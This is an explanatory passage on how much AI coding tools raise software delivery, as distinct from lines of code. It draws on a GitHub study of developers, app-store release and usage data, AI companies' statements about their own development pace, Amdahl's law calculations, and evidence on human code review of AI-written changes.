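Merged code still has to be released before users get it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied these later stages using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

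The table gives the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version of a program that its developers have packaged for use.

| | Autocomplete | Agents that a developer supervises | Agents that work alone | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
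| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | about 30% |

Counting lines of code exaggerates the gain, because AI tends to write more lines than necessary. But even the increase in commits was six times the increase in releases.

The 30% increase in releases may understate what users gained. A team that releases a new version every month could put twice as many features in each one without changing the number of releases. Demirer and colleagues also had to leave out developers who had published no releases shortly before adopting AI, which excludes anyone who published a first program with its help. Estimates for individual tools range from almost no increase in releases for users of OpenAI's Codex to 29% for users of Claude Code.

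To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues describe each stage of the work as a combination of what the previous stage produced and human effort. If the previous stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

(θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ)

Here θ measures how much the stage depends on what it receives, and ρ measures how easily more of that input can replace human effort. When ρ is −1, the formula is Amdahl's law, with θ as the share of coding and A as the speedup. The autocomplete results fit best when θ is about 0.75 and ρ is about −3. With those values, unlimited input from one stage would raise the next stage's output by only 59%. Under Amdahl's law with the same θ, output could quadruple.

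When applied to all the stages, the formula predicts that autocomplete's 228% increase in lines of code would raise releases by 9%, close to the 10% that Demirer and colleagues measured. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9%, because the 228% increase already produces nearly all the possible gain.

That result applies only if AI does no more than help to write lines of code. Agents also help with later stages, and their effects there were larger than the formula predicts. For example, agents that work alone submit pull requests themselves, and they increased pull requests twice as much as they increased commits. Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised and treat its fit as suggestive.

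### Whether anyone uses the new software

More software has reached the public. Developers added between 30,000 and 50,000 apps a month to Apple's App Store from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month to 13,000. The increase on Google's app store was smaller, and SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, had none.

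Total use of new apps did not increase as more were released. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months and found no rise on any of the three stores with such data. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

They conclude that the additional apps are mostly not reaching users. That seems right on average, but the number of apps that find an audience may have grown. If Apple's store went from 40,000 new apps a month to 80,000 over that period, the number with at least ten ratings would have risen from 8,400 to 11,200. Some users may have found an app that suits them better even though the total number of ratings stayed the same.

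The additional apps may be poor, or people may have no time to try them. The data fits both explanations. It also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, which can be very valuable to 50 employees without ever appearing in an app store.

### What AI companies say about their own work

The companies that make these models are among their heaviest users. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September, however, the company said it had not seen a sustained doubling of its development pace that it could attribute to AI.

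These statements are compatible, because the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of speed. Claude's share would be 80% if an engineer who used to write 100 lines a day now wrote 20 and left 80 to Claude, which leaves the total unchanged. It would also be 80% if the engineer still wrote 100 lines and Claude added 400, which makes the total five times as large.

By Amdahl's law, even instant coding could double the pace only if coding had taken at least half the time. Developing an AI model also involves choosing experiments and waiting for computers to run them, so the fact that the pace hasn't doubled is weak evidence about how well Claude programs. In an earlier survey that O'Reilly describes, 132 of Anthropic's engineers reported an average productivity gain of 50%, but METR's 2025 trial is a good reason to be cautious about such estimates.

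Epoch AI studied OpenAI through the public code of its Codex tool, using language models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have taken to produce each merged pull request from 41 core contributors. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributors' working days produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by this estimate, more than any unaided engineer could do in a day. The share was 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

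### Do the limits depend on people?

This evidence may mean that review, coordination and demand limit the benefit of faster coding however skilled the models become. It could instead mean that they limit it only while people are still involved, in which case much of the gap between code and finished software would close once AI took over the later stages as well.

If the limits are permanent, better models should keep increasing the amount of code written, while releases and use grow much more slowly. Companies that stop human code review should eventually see more breakdowns and higher maintenance costs. If people are the bottleneck, the gap between commits and releases should narrow with each generation of tools, and teams that let AI review their code should deliver faster without more faults.

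The gains should also accelerate if people are the bottleneck. This is Amdahl's law again, for an AI that does part of the work ten times as fast as people:

| Share of the work that AI does | Delivery speeds up by |
|---|---|
| 40% | 1.56 times |
| 70% | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times |
| 100% | 10 times |

Automating the last 10% of the work yields a larger gain than automating the first 70%. So modest gains today are poor evidence that gains will remain modest, although the last 10% may also be the hardest to automate.

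Demand probably limits the gain however skilled the model is, at least for consumer apps, because better programming can't give people more hours to use them. The limit is weaker where users are already waiting, such as employees who have wanted a slow reporting program fixed for years. Learning what users want can also take time that no model can save, as with the dentist's booking program.

It is less clear how much AI would help with coordination. Agents don't need meetings, but the copies of Claude that built the C compiler still interfered with one another's work. Demirer told MIT Sloan that AI tools can clear a bottleneck as long as the process doesn't depend on technical or institutional knowledge. That exception matters most for old systems like the payroll program.

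The evidence that people are the bottleneck is strongest for review. The company that He and colleagues studied handed much of it to AI and kept delivering, with no early sign of serious harm. Even so, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to get from their first human review to merging, which suggests that people were still holding them up. Some programmers have gone further. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public codebases from 224 AI organisations, where people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI. For contributors who run whole fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%. (Those contributors had an unusually low rate of about 50% even before such tools existed.)

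A company can always speed up delivery by dropping human review, so faster delivery doesn't show that the review was unnecessary. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected many patches that had passed the tests. A company could find out whether its low-risk changes need human review by letting AI alone approve a random half of them, then counting the faults and repair hours in both halves over the next two years.
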